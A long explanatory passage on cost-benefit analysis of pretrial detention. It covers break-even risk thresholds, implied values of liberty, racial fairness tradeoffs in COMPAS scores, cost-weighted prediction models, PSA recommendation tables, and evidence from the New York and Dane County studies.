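A shift in the break-even probability affects only people whose risk lies between the old value and the new one. Baughman estimated the chance of a new felony arrest before trial for defendants in large counties, and the average was 11%. Applied to 1,000 defendants, her estimates give this distribution:

| Risk of a new felony arrest | People | Detained if the break-even probability is at the top of this band |
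|---|---|---|
| 5% or less | 222 | 778 |
| 6% to 10% | 296 | 482 |
| 11% to 15% | 229 | 253 |
| 16% to 20% | 149 | 104 |
| 21% to 25% | 70 | 34 |
| 26% or more | 34 | – |

Raising the break-even probability from 5% to 10% frees 296 people, while raising it from 20% to 25% frees 70. A disagreement about prices therefore matters most when many defendants have predicted risks near the break-even probability, which in these counties happens below about 15%. If all plausible prices put the break-even probability between 10% and 20%, the court would release 518 people and detain 104 whichever prices it used. The decision for the other 378 would depend on the prices chosen.

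When courts use a score with only a few bands, the number of people detained changes in sudden jumps instead. In the two New Mexico districts described earlier, about 20% of people with a PSA score of 3 had a new arrest or charge, as did 28% of people with a 4. Raising the break-even probability from 21% to 27% therefore changes no decisions, but raising it from 27% to 29% means everyone with a 4 is released.

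The number of changed decisions can also make a disagreement look more important than it is. If the starting prices are right, jailing a man with a 20% risk of robbery costs society only $692 more than releasing him, while jailing a man with a 2% risk costs $9,438 more than releasing him. An analyst should report the total cost of the decisions that change as well as their number.

### The values behind an existing policy

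As the proof by Corbett-Davies and colleagues implies, officials who decide how many people to detain have also put a price on liberty, even if they never state it. To find that price, an analyst runs the rule backwards. If the court detains the riskiest people first and officials are happy with where they stopped,

**implied cost of a detention = risk of the last person detained × harm of the crime.**

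Wheeler gives an example with nearly 3,000 defendants from the Broward County data. A risk model predicted 1,200 new crimes if the court released everyone. To limit new crimes to 200, the court would have to detain the 1,500 people with the highest risk, down to a risk of 36%. If each crime costs $10,000, Wheeler's illustrative figure, officials who chose that limit would be putting the cost of a detention at $3,600.

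The last person detained shows the smallest reduction in expected crime that officials think justifies detention. Using the average person detained gives a different and misleading answer, because the first people detained are much riskier than the last. The 1,500 detentions prevent 1,000 expected crimes, or two for every three people, which would suggest a value of about $6,700.

Errors in the risk estimates carry over to the implied value. Wheeler warns that the model greatly overestimated crime in this sample. If the true risks were half as high, the last detention would prevent 0.18 crimes, and the implied value would fall to $1,800.

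The same method gives a rough estimate of how much the judges in Baughman's data, who detained 38% of felony defendants, treated a detention as costing. If they had picked the riskiest 38%, the last person detained would have had about a 12% chance of a new felony arrest. If that arrest is valued at the cost of a robbery, the implied cost of a detention is about $5,800. Baughman's average cost of detention suggests that people waited about four months for their cases to end, so $5,800 is less than $50 a day. The county spends $20 a day on one more prisoner, which leaves less than $30 for everything the person and their family lose. Even someone earning $20,000 a year loses $55 a day in wages alone. The judges may have had worse crimes than robbery in mind, or crimes that never lead to an arrest, and either would raise the implied cost.

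But those judges did not detain only the riskiest people. Baughman found six characteristics that made detention more worthwhile: a violent charge, four or more previous arrests, previous time in jail or prison, a previous missed court date, an open case or sentence at the time of arrest, and being 19 or younger. Judges detained 18.6% of the people with none of these, although releasing such a person cost an average of $4,181. They also released 30% of the people Baughman identified as high-risk, whose release she priced at $159,519. That figure seems too high, given that the average cost of release for everyone was $19,500. Even if the true figure were a quarter of that, or about $40,000, no single value of liberty could explain both groups of decisions, because judges would have to be treating detention as costing less than $4,181 for the first group and more than $40,000 for the second.

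Two explanations besides inconsistency are likely. Judges may have known things that the data left out, such as a threat or a supportive family. And many low-risk people were probably in jail only because they couldn't pay bail. An analyst can infer values from a policy only to the extent that someone chose whom to detain.

A county that relies on risk labels can also set a value unintentionally. In their Broward County analysis, Corbett-Davies and colleagues assumed that the court would detain 30% of defendants because COMPAS rated that share medium or high risk, with scores of 5 or more out of 10. If a county jailed everyone with those labels, the cutoff between 4 and 5 would determine how much liberty it gave up to prevent a violent crime.

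### Who should choose the values

Critics have called risk tools too lenient in some cities and too harsh in others. Wheeler points out that both complaints can be true, because officials can set the threshold wherever they like. Statistics can't determine where it should be. In Babii and colleagues' approach, the decision-maker usually supplies the losses from each kind of mistake, sometimes using a cost-benefit study, before the analyst fits a model.

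An analyst who uses a published price is still making part of that choice. Abrams and Rohlfs, who valued 90 days of freedom at about $1,000, found that the best bail levels were similar to the levels courts had set before bail reform, though their estimates were imprecise. Stevenson and Mayson, who asked people to compare jail with crime, concluded that detention to prevent crime is almost never justified. The studies differ in other ways too, but accepting the $1,000 figure means accepting much of the case for existing practice.

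A legislature is a better choice than individual judges or the county to set the values placed on costs and benefits. It can debate the values in public and apply them to everyone, and voters can hold its members responsible for them. It could state them in a form people can argue about, such as the largest number of days in jail it would accept to prevent one unarmed robbery. If each judge chose the values, two people with the same risk could get different decisions because their judges disagree about how bad a robbery is. If the county chose them, it would have a reason to count its own jail budget and leave out the wages and housing that detained people lose.

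Legislators may still undervalue liberty, since most voters find it easier to imagine being robbed than being jailed. The survey method helps because each respondent has to imagine both harms, as its users explain in Inquest. A legislature need not adopt the median answer, but if it chooses a value 50 times lower for a day in jail, it should explain why. On Stevenson and Mayson's reading of the law, the value also could not leave out the detained person's suffering, as the $20 figure does. Judges would then decide the facts of each case, such as how likely a robbery is and whether the person has a gun.

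### When the plausible range covers most defendants

After this, the answer for hundreds of people in every thousand may still depend on the values. How a court should handle those cases depends on the source of the uncertainty.

If the uncertainty is about facts, the court can average over the possibilities. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that a robbery by the man would be armed, and uses the high price for an armed robbery and the middle price for an unarmed one. The expected harm of a robbery is then about $80,200, and the break-even probability is 13%. His risk of robbery is 10%, which is below that, so he goes free. He would stay in jail if the chance of a gun were above about 18%.

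Averaging works less well for disagreements about values. If one legislator thinks a robbery is as bad as three days in jail and another thinks it is as bad as 140, the midpoint of about 72 days may be nobody's view. The court needs a default for people who would be detained under one view and released under the other.

*Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) illustrates how much the default can matter. It used the Dane County trial to look for a better cutoff for the PSA's violence flag, which appears when a person has at least four points. Everyone with four or more points was flagged when the judge saw the PSA, so the researchers couldn't directly measure the effect of removing the flag. They assumed the worst effect consistent with the data and their assumptions, and looked for the cutoff with the best result in that case.

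If a new violent crime was between 1 and 11 times as costly as raising the flag, the best cutoff was six points, which would remove 95% of the flags. From 11 times upwards, the method kept the existing cutoff of four because the researchers could not rule out that changing it would lead to enough extra violence to outweigh the benefits. This does not show that four is the right cutoff when crimes are serious. When the researchers assigned the cost to the judge's decision to require cash bail instead of to the flag, they found no new rule that would reliably improve on the old one.

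*Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* favors the existing rule when the evidence is uncertain. This makes sense for an agency that wants to avoid making things worse, but it protects harsh rules as well as lenient ones. Release is a better default for detention decisions. The federal statute starts from release, and *Salerno* upheld detention where the government proves the danger by clear and convincing evidence. If the government can justify jailing someone only by choosing one contested price over another, it has not made a strong case for detention.

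If the court followed that default and released all 378 people in the uncertain group above, whose risks are between 10% and 20%, it should expect about 57 of them to be arrested for a new felony before trial. Officials should publish that number along with the number of people who would otherwise have gone to jail.

Supervision can reduce the cost, and the case for it depends much less on the disputed prices. At Baughman's figure of $9 a day, 30 days of supervision for the man with a 10% risk costs $270. At the lowest robbery price, supervision is worthwhile if it cuts his risk to below about 7.8%. At the middle price, cutting it to 9.4% is enough. These figures leave out the burden on him of reporting to an officer for 30 days, but it would have to be large to come close to the harm of 30 days in jail.

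## Different weights and thresholds for different people

The man with a 10% risk of robbery has so far been an average defendant, for whom each day in jail costs $347. But one person may lose a job and a home because of a week in jail, while another loses neither. Their break-even probabilities therefore differ, so a court that weighs costs and benefits may have to jail one and release the other, even if they have the same risk.

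### When high-risk people have the most to lose

Yang objects to detaining on risk alone because high-risk defendants may also be "high-harm", meaning jail damages them most. Her invented example has 100 defendants, with costs and benefits in arbitrary units.

| Group | People | Benefit of detaining each | Cost of detaining each | Decision by costs and benefits | Decision by risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
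| High risk | 10 | 100 | 115 | Release | Detain |
| Medium risk | 60 | 50 | 70 | Release | Detain |
| Low risk | 30 | 40 | 5 | Detain | Release |

Detaining by risk does 1,350 units more harm than good. Detaining only the low-risk group does 1,050 units more good than harm.

The example shows only that this could happen, and the evidence that it does is mixed. In Philadelphia and Miami-Dade, people facing drug charges were more likely than other defendants to miss court or have a new arrest before their case ended. Detention also made them more likely to plead guilty and less likely to have a formal job. Yang also cites research on wrongful convictions, which found that being young and having a criminal record help predict them. Both also raise a person's PSA scores.

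But Yang also reports that detention seems to do more harm to people with short criminal records, who usually get low risk scores. Dobbie and colleagues' estimates of later crime showed the same pattern but were imprecise. If harm mostly falls as risk rises, a risk score puts defendants in roughly the right order for detention, and the court only has to choose the right threshold.

Yang proposes that courts build a "net benefit" score, which would predict both the risk of releasing a defendant and the harm of detaining them. A court would need to record what happens to defendants' jobs and housing as well as their new arrests and missed hearings. Analysts would then predict risk from the records of released people and harm from the records of detained people. The harms would include wrongful conviction, losing a home, being unable to find work, and later crime.

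Predicting how much detention would harm different people is difficult because, for every harm, analysts must compare detained people with similar people who were released. Suppose half of the detained construction workers in a county have no job a year later. If 40% of similar workers whom judges released have no job either, detention put ten workers in a hundred out of work, not fifty. A model built only on data from detained people would predict fifty. Even the study of 421,000 cases in Philadelphia and Miami-Dade could not establish whether detention affects people with recent offences differently from people without them. Wrongful convictions are even harder to predict because court records don't show which convictions are wrong.

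A reliable harm score for individuals is probably a long way off, but a judge can account for some large differences in harm without one. Corbett-Davies and colleagues give the example of a defendant who is the only person caring for her children. A lawyer can establish that at the hearing, and it plainly increases the harm of jailing her.

### Lost earnings and the unemployed

Counting each person's own lost income has the uncomfortable result that detention costs less for people who earn less. Of the $347 a day that Babii and colleagues assign to detention, $85 is lost income, based on an average of $31,028 a year. The table replaces that average with the person's own earnings and keeps everything else the same, for 30 days in jail and a robbery that costs $48,589.

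| Earnings per year | Lost income per day | Cost of 30 days in jail | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $7,860 | 16% |
| $20,000 | $55 | $9,510 | 20% |
| $31,028 | $85 | $10,410 | 21% |
| $100,000 | $274 | $16,080 | 33% |

A cost-benefit rule would detain an unemployed man with an 18% risk of robbery but release a man with the same risk who earns $20,000. It would release someone earning $100,000 even at a 30% risk. The gap would widen if Yang's $18,960 in lost future earnings applied only to people with jobs. The break-even probability would then rise to 60% for the average earner and stay at 16% for the unemployed man.

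The arithmetic is right, since lost wages are a real cost of detention. But a rule like this would jail people partly for being poor, which is one of the main complaints about money bail.

Yang suggests two remedies. The first is to predict whether a person will lose a job and ignore how much it pays. A cleaner and a lawyer with the same chance of losing their jobs would then have the same threshold, though both would still be harder to detain than someone without a job. The second is to cap by law the income that counts. With a cap of $20,000, everyone earning that much or more would have a break-even probability of 20%, only four percentage points above the unemployed man's.

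She also points out that judges may already favour people with jobs, and that a score could do this more consistently. That is true, but the unemployed man would then lose out in every courtroom instead of only some.

A simpler remedy is to use the average for everyone, as Babii and colleagues do. This counts wages the unemployed man doesn't have, but zero is also wrong for him. Dobbie and colleagues found that detention reduced employment three to four years later mainly through convictions, and a conviction can keep an unemployed person from finding work. A dollar also usually matters more to someone with less money. The person earning $20,000 and the person earning $100,000 both lose all their pay while in jail, and the second isn't obviously worse off.

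A court should probably give a day of lost liberty and work the same value for everyone, as Stevenson and Mayson's survey does by measuring harm in jail time. It can then add particular harms that don't depend on income, such as a child left without a carer or the likely loss of a home.

Whether to count individual wages also affects racial disparities. If Black defendants in a county are less likely to have jobs, counting individual wages will lower their thresholds on average, even though the formula doesn't include race.

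### What ProPublica found in Broward County

The main dispute about race and risk scores began with *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica. ProPublica obtained COMPAS scores for over 7,000 people arrested in Broward County in 2013 and 2014, then checked which of them faced new charges within two years. Of the people COMPAS marked as likely to reoffend, 61% were arrested again, but only 20% of those it marked as likely to commit a violent crime went on to do so.

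COMPAS misclassified Black and white defendants at roughly the same overall rate, but in different ways. Among people who did not reoffend, it wrongly marked Black defendants as future offenders almost twice as often as white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it more often marked white defendants as low risk. After adjusting for criminal history, later offending, age and sex, Angwin and colleagues found that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher risk score for any new crime, and 77% more likely to get one for violent crime. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, disputed the analysis.

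This seems to contradict Corbett-Davies and colleagues' finding, from the same data, that a given COMPAS score meant about the same chance of rearrest for white and Black defendants. Among people who scored 7 out of 10, 60% of white defendants and 61% of Black defendants were rearrested, and the other scores showed a similar pattern.

Both findings can be true. Suppose a score correctly sorts people into those with a 60% risk and those with a 20% risk, and the court detains everyone with a 60% risk. Each group below has 100 people, but more people in group A have the higher risk.

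| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a 60% risk, all detained | 50 | 20 |
| People with a 20% risk, all released | 50 | 80 |
| Would not reoffend | 60 | 72 |
| Of these, detained | 20 (33%) | 8 (11%) |
| Would reoffend | 40 | 28 |
| Of these, released | 10 (25%) | 16 (57%) |

The score is perfectly calibrated in both groups, but a person in group A who would have stayed out of trouble is three times as likely to go to jail as such a person in group B. The fourth row shows these false positive rates, which differ because the groups contain different numbers of high-risk people. Corbett-Davies and colleagues cite a proof by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan that, except in special cases, a calibrated score's average among non-reoffenders and its average among reoffenders cannot both be equal across groups.

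Two groups with the same average risk can still have different detention rates under a single threshold. Suppose everyone in one group has a 30% risk, while half of another group has a 10% risk and half has a 50% risk. Both groups average 30%, but a threshold of 40% would detain nobody in the first group and half of the second.

A difference in false positive rates therefore does not prove that a score is biased, but it is still a real difference in who goes to jail, and a court may want to reduce it.

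### Why a single threshold prevents the most harm

Corbett-Davies and colleagues asked what a court gives up by equalizing outcomes between groups. Under their utility function, introduced earlier, detaining someone is worthwhile only when their risk is above c, the cost of detention measured in violent crimes. Race does not appear in the function, so the best rule applies the same threshold to everyone.

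Setting different thresholds for different groups prevents fewer expected crimes than setting one threshold and detaining the same number of people. Suppose a court detains white defendants with risks above 20% and Black defendants with risks above 40%. It would jail a white defendant with a 25% risk and release a Black defendant with a 35% risk. Releasing the first and jailing the second would keep the number of people in jail the same and prevent an extra 0.1 expected crimes. The court could keep making such swaps until the thresholds were equal.

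They then considered three definitions of fairness:

- **Statistical parity** requires the court to detain the same share of each racial group. The best way to do this is to detain the riskiest people in each group up to that share. If one group has more high-risk people, its threshold must be higher.
- **Conditional statistical parity** requires equal shares only among people who are alike in some legitimate respect, such as the number of past convictions. The thresholds then depend on both race and that number.
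- **Predictive equality** requires equal false positive rates. In the example above, the court could bring group A's rate down to 11% by releasing about two thirds of its people with a 60% risk, while still jailing everyone in group B with the same risk.

The proof for predictive equality uses another exchange. Suppose a court detains someone with a 20% risk and releases two people from the same group who each have a 60% risk. If it instead releases the first person and detains the other two, the expected number of false positives stays at 0.8, but the expected number of crimes prevented rises from 0.2 to 1.2. This requires one extra detention, which the model treats as less harmful than one crime, so the exchange is an improvement. The best rule within each group is therefore a threshold, and the thresholds will generally differ between groups.

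The argument for a single threshold assumes that detention costs the same for everyone. If jailing a woman who is caring for her children costs more than jailing other people, her threshold should be higher, whatever her race. The same comparison between expected harm and the cost of jail still applies to everyone.

### The price of equal rates

To measure the tradeoff, Corbett-Davies and colleagues used data on 3,377 Black and white defendants from Broward. They built a model that used everything recorded about each person except race to predict violent rearrest within two years. It ranked people slightly better than COMPAS, with an AUC of 0.75 against 0.73, and adding race did not improve it. They assumed that the court would detain 30% of defendants under every rule, then compared each fair rule with a single threshold for everyone.

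| Constraint | Increase in violent crime by released people | Share of detained people whom a single threshold would release |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 9% | 17% |
| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Equal detention rates for people with similar numbers of past convictions | 4% | 10% |

With a single threshold, the court would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people who had no new violent arrest, it would detain 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

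For every 1,000 defendants, equal detention rates would mean releasing about 50 Black defendants whom the single threshold would jail, and jailing about 50 less risky white defendants instead. If 70 of the 700 people released (10%) would otherwise have been arrested for a violent crime within two years, a 9% increase would add about six people. If the daily risk is constant, the increase over a 90-day wait for trial would be about one person. That harm is real, but someone thinking about the wait for trial might expect a much larger one from the phrase "9% more violent crime".

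The needless detentions in the last column come from holding the jail population fixed. A court could also equalize detention rates by keeping the white threshold where it is and releasing more Black defendants until it detained 18% of each group. Nobody new would go to jail, but crime by released defendants would rise. Which detentions count as needless also depends on the 30% limit. If a court using that limit already jails too many people, some of the detentions under the single threshold are needless too.

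Separate thresholds also face a legal obstacle, because a court could release a Black defendant and detain an equally risky white one. Corbett-Davies and colleagues think this would probably trigger strict scrutiny, the most demanding test US courts apply under the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

They suggest some ways to reduce the harm without separate thresholds. Better data would reduce mistakes about everyone, and with a higher threshold, courts would jail fewer harmless people of every race. Courts could also replace jail with supervision, so that a mistake harms the person less. Yang reports that continuous electronic monitoring costs $2.77 to $9.04 a day, though she found no study that reliably measured how much crime it prevents.

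A single threshold does not guarantee equal treatment either. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release every white defendant. In both racial groups, 20% of people would reoffend, and the threshold for detention is 30%. The official uses arrest records to sort Black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores white defendants' records and gives them all a risk of 20%. The scores are calibrated for both groups, yet the only people jailed are the Black defendants with a score of 40%. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had done this on purpose, but careless design could have a similar effect. A court therefore has to check which information a score uses, as well as whether its percentages are right.

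### Whether arrests are a fair measure

These cost estimates all use arrests to measure crime. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* argues that this overstates the cost of fairness. If police arrest Black people more readily, a model that predicts arrests well may predict crime badly, and a fairness constraint that makes it worse at predicting arrests could leave its predictions of crime just as accurate or even improve them.

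Suppose that 40% of the people in each of two groups would commit a serious crime if released. Police arrest 50% of the offenders in one group and 40% of those in the other, so risk estimates based on arrests would be 20% and 16%. A court with a threshold of 18% would jail everyone in the first group and nobody in the second, although both groups are equally dangerous. To apply the same threshold for risk of crime to both groups, the court would need a different threshold for risk of arrest in each.

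Corbett-Davies and colleagues illustrate separate thresholds with 20% for Black defendants and 10% for white defendants. Those thresholds would represent the same risk of crime only if police were twice as likely to arrest a Black offender as a white offender for the same conduct. If the arrest bias were smaller, a court using them would still release some people who were more dangerous than others it jailed.

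A gap that large is more plausible for minor offences, where police have more choice about whom to stop and arrest. Corbett-Davies and colleagues measured violent crime, and cite research by Skeem and Lowenkamp which found that the racial make-up of people arrested for violence matches victims' reports and offenders' own accounts. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* replies that reliable data on who commits crime do not exist. But without such data, nobody can show that a constraint makes predictions of crime more accurate either. The objection is strong against scores that predict any new arrest, but weaker against the estimates of 4% to 9%.

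The paper also reports direct evidence of bias in COMPAS. Black defendants' risk scores were 12% to 19% higher than those of other defendants with similar recorded characteristics, and Hispanic defendants' scores were 5% to 9% higher. The paper uses three methods to make these comparisons: giving more weight to people from underrepresented groups, matching similar people, and using a machine-learning method called a causal forest.

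If these gaps arose simply because the scores exaggerate Black defendants' chance of rearrest, Black defendants with a score of 7 should have been rearrested less often than white defendants with a 7, but the rates were 60% and 61%. COMPAS uses more than 100 factors, so it may pick up differences that the public data leave out. Or the scores and the arrests may be biased in the same direction, which would support the paper's argument. The Broward data alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

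The paper also found that a standard model was 89% accurate for people who are not Black and 81% accurate for Black people. But accuracy is a poor basis for comparing groups. A model that predicted "no" for everyone would be 90% accurate in a group where 10% of people have the outcome and 80% accurate in a group where 20% do.

### Building the costs into a model

The methods so far predict risk first and then apply a threshold. Babii and colleagues instead include the costs when training the model, and apply their method to pretrial detention.

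The method starts with logistic regression, a standard way to predict a yes-or-no outcome. An ordinary version gives every past case the same weight, and analysts often classify people as future offenders if their predicted risk is above 50%. The weighted version gives a case more weight if a mistake about that person would cost more. If the person reoffended, the weight is the extra cost of releasing them instead of detaining them; if they did not, it is the extra cost of detaining them instead of releasing them.

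In Wheeler's example, the crime costs $10,000 and detention costs $4,700, so the weights are $5,300 for people who reoffend and $4,700 for people who do not. Among 100 similar people with a 47% risk, the 47 who reoffend have a total weight of 47 × 5,300, or 249,100. The 53 who do not reoffend have the same total, 53 × 4,700. The weighted model therefore gives these people a score of 50%. Anyone with a higher risk scores above 50%, so the usual 50% cutoff now matches the break-even probability of 47%.

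With enough data and a flexible model, predicting risk without weights and then using a 47% threshold gives the same decisions as weighting. Weighting helps most when the model is too simple to be accurate for everyone, because it prioritizes accuracy in the cases where mistakes do the most harm. A fair test should therefore compare the weighted model with an ordinary model that uses the cost-based threshold. If the ordinary model uses a 50% threshold, some of the improvement may come from the change in threshold.

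Weighting also has drawbacks for courts. If the crime costs $100,000, people with a 10% risk get a weighted score of about 69%. A judge who mistook that score for the chance of a crime would greatly overestimate the risk. If a legislature changed the value assigned to a day in jail, analysts would have to retrain the model. With a separate risk estimate, the court would only have to change the threshold.

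In the November 2021 version of their paper, Babii and colleagues report these results for the Broward data:

| | Ordinary logistic regression | Weighted logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost, in the paper's units | 6,680 | 5,909 |
| People detained | 283 | 349 |
| Would have reoffended | 178 | 206 |
| False positives | 105 | 143 |
| Cost of the false positives | 2,415 | 3,289 |

Weighting lowers the total cost by 12% because it puts 66 more people in jail. Of these, 28 would have reoffended and 38 would not. Detaining them is worthwhile only if each detention costs less than 42% as much as the crime it might prevent. Whether the weighted model is better therefore depends on the prices assigned to detention and crime, several of which are doubtful.

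One problem is the scaling factor mentioned earlier, which cuts the benefit of preventing crime to a twentieth. Suppose an analyst using Wheeler's figures also counts a $48,589 benefit from preventing a robbery. The threshold is 8% with the full benefit, 38% with a twentieth of it, and 47% with none. No fact about crime or jail determines which factor is right, so whoever picks it largely decides how many people to detain.

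They also use one price for all future crime, although RAND's price for a robbery is about 31 times its price for a theft. Releasing someone likely to shoplift therefore looks as costly as releasing someone equally likely to commit robbery.

The two-year outcome also exaggerates the benefit, because the 28 additional reoffenders had two years in which to be arrested. If the daily risk were constant, jailing all 66 people for 90 days would prevent new arrests for only about four of them.

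The printed loss functions also seem to swap the costs of the two kinds of mistake. A false positive, which is the detention of someone who would not have reoffended, should cost $347 for each day in jail. The flat cost of a future crime, 23 in the paper's units, should apply only to people who reoffend after release. But dividing the total cost of the false positives by their number gives exactly 23 for both models (2,415/105 and 3,289/143), so the paper appears to have applied the cost of a future crime to false positives.

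If so, the fall from 6,680 to 5,909 is not evidence that weighted training saves money. The mathematics of the method is unaffected, because it doesn't depend on this application. Babii and colleagues revised the paper in November 2025 under a new title, *Binary Choice under Asymmetric Loss in a Data-Rich Environment*, so anyone using the figures should first check the loss functions in the latest version.

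### Weights for racial groups

Babii and colleagues also allow a decision-maker to give more weight to losses in cases involving a particular group. In one of their examples, a single weight multiplies every loss for that group. This sounds like a way to protect the group from needless detention, but it leaves the threshold exactly where it was. If k is the weight, the general threshold becomes

**k(FP − TN) / [k(FN − TP) + k(FP − TN)],**

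and k cancels. The table shows this with Wheeler's figures, along with weights that apply to only some of the losses.

| What the court doubles for one group | Threshold for that group |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 47% |
| Every loss | 47% |
| Only the cost of false positives | 64% |
| The cost of detention for everyone detained | 94% |
| Only the cost of crime by released people | 23.5% |

Doubling every loss for a group makes jailing a person in the group twice as bad, but it also makes a robbery by that person twice as bad, so the two changes offset each other.

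A weight on every loss can still affect training. Doubling a group's weight is like including each of its cases twice, so a simple model will fit that group more closely and perhaps fit others less closely. This could improve predictions for Black defendants if the model was built mostly on white defendants and predicts poorly for Black defendants, but it would not make the court more reluctant to jail someone whose risk it already knows. The results above don't include even this kind of weight in the cost of false positives, each of which costs 23 regardless of the person's race.

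A decision-maker who wants to change the threshold has to give more weight to either the harm of detention or the harm of crime. A court that sets thresholds of 20% for Black defendants and 10% for white defendants is treating detention as twice as harmful to Black defendants, or crimes by Black defendants as half as harmful to their victims. Few people would defend the second judgment. The first could be right on average if detention more often causes Black defendants to lose their homes or plead guilty. But a court with evidence of those harms could count them for each person who faces them, whatever their race, and would then not need separate thresholds by race.

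## What judges and courts do with the result

In courts that use the PSA, judges see a recommendation, which comes from the scores and the county's own table. Judges rarely see a threshold as a number. According to Imai, Shin and colleagues, the judge receives the recommendation in a printout or computer file, along with the three scores, the nine facts behind them, and the past events those facts summarise.

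### How a table contains a threshold

In Dane County, the recommendation was one of four levels, from a signature bond to a cash bond with the strictest conditions. This invented table, for a county that doesn't use cash bail, shows how such a scheme works:

| PSA score for a new arrest | Non-violent misdemeanour | Non-violent felony | Violent felony |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Release on a promise to return | Release on a promise to return | Supervision |
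| 3 or 4 | Release on a promise to return | Supervision | Supervision |
| 5 or 6 | Supervision | Supervision | Detention hearing |

The line between 4 and 5 in the last column is the threshold for seeking detention, and it implies a dollar value for liberty. In the two New Mexico districts described earlier, 28% of people with a score of 4 and 34% of people with a 5 had a new arrest or charge over an average of 114 days. Suppose those rates apply here, supervision prevents no crime, and the average new crime costs $10,000, as in Wheeler's example. Officials who recommend jail for scores of 5 and above are then putting the total cost of 114 days in jail at between $2,800 and $3,400, or $25 to $30 a day. The county spends about $20 a day on each additional prisoner, which leaves $5 to $10 a day for everything the person loses. The officials may have had much worse crimes in mind for this column,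 but a defence lawyer couldn't tell that from the table.

No court seems to have calculated its cut-offs from stated costs of crime and jail. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on how algorithms affect judges' decisions, also treats the choice of cut-off as a value judgement. Imai, Shin and colleagues leave it to future research to get officials to state their values.

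### The New York City study

How closely judges should follow such a table depends partly on how well they predict without one. The early case for algorithms came from New York City's bail records. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a model on these records and simulated what would have happened if it had chosen whom to jail. They used gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of those before it. This method is far more flexible than the PSA's table of points.

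To deal with selective labels, Kleinberg and colleagues used the fact that the city assigned cases to judges at random and that some judges released many more people than others.

Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each hear 1,000 similar cases. The lenient judge releases 900 people, of whom 150 miss court. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 120 miss court. The researchers start with the lenient judge's 900 and remove the 100 people the model rates as riskiest, as if they had been jailed. If 50 of those 100 missed court, then 100 of the remaining 800 did, which is 20 fewer than under the strict judge for the same number of releases. The researchers don't have to guess how any of these 800 people would behave, because the lenient judge released them all.

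This method can't cover the people whom even the most lenient judges jailed. When a simulation released some of them, Kleinberg and colleagues tried several assumptions about how those people would have behaved.

"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" estimates that a risk model could cut crime by up to 24.7% while jailing the same share of people, or cut the share in jail by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. The model could reduce racial disparities at the same time. But as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note, "crime" in this study mainly means a missed court date.

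Neither comparison needs a price for liberty. If the court jails J people at a cost of D each, and released people miss C court dates at a cost of F each, the total harm is

**DJ + FC.**

Lowering either C or J while the other stays the same reduces the total, whatever D and F are. Legislators who disagree about how bad a day in jail is could therefore agree on either change. This assumes that the people jailed using the model would suffer no more, on average, than the people the judges jailed. If they included more sole carers of children, for example, the same number of detentions would do more harm.

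Choosing between fewer missed court dates and fewer detentions requires putting a dollar value on each. Suppose judges jail 250 of 1,000 people and 100 of those released miss court. Cutting missed dates by 24.7% is worth about $12,800 at the $518 per missed date that Babii and colleagues used. Cutting detentions by 41.9% keeps about 105 people out of jail, which is worth over $36,000 at $347 a day, even if each would have spent only one day there. At those values, a court should use better predictions to release more people.

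### Whether judges have other aims

A judge may have a good reason to jail someone who is unlikely to miss court, such as a concern about violence, or to release someone riskier, such as letting that person keep a job. A study that measures judges against only one goal will count decisions made for other goals as errors, which economists call the omitted-payoff problem.

New York's statute focuses on failure to appear, so judges' other aims should have mattered less there than in most states. The gains also remained after Kleinberg and colleagues allowed for the possibility that judges cared about defendants' employment or marriage, and violent crime fell in their simulations too.

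Judges tended to release high-risk people whose current charge was minor and to treat low-risk people with serious charges as if they were high-risk. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that judges give the current charge too much weight. A judge who cared mostly about preventing a rare but terrible crime might make the same decisions on purpose, but the simulated fall in violent crime is evidence that this isn't the whole explanation.

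Two other results are harder to explain by different aims. Stricter judges jailed extra people from across the whole range of risk, rather than just the next-riskiest after those whom lenient judges jailed. And a model trained to copy the judges' decisions did better than the judges. Such a model picks up what judges usually do with a given kind of case and leaves out day-to-day variation, so that variation apparently did more harm than good.

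Rambachan reanalysed the New York data with fewer assumptions about what judges want. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, he estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Because this is a minimum, the other 80% don't necessarily predict well. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that an algorithm did better than judges when it replaced only the decisions on which judges made systematic mistakes. When it replaced every decision, including those with no clear error, whether it did better depended on how much weight the policymaker gave to avoiding jail relative to preventing misconduct.

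### The Wisconsin trial

Dane County ran a randomised trial to test what happens when a judge sees a score but still makes the decision. A simulation in which the model decides can't show this. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and court staff gave the judge a printout with the PSA and its recommendation only if the number ended in an even digit. Prosecutors couldn't influence the numbers, so the cases with and without a printout should have been alike.

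The county assigned cases this way from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Imai and colleagues analysed the first year's cases, counting only each person's first arrest, and followed people for 12 months.

| | Judge did not see the PSA (943 cases) | Judge saw the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Cash bond up to $1,000 | 14.0% | 13.7% |
| Larger cash bond | 11.2% | 11.9% |
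| Missed a court date | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New criminal activity | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New violent criminal activity | 5.2% | 6.3% |

All of these differences could be due to chance. The trial was large enough to rule out a big change in the use of cash bonds, but not a change of three or four percentage points.

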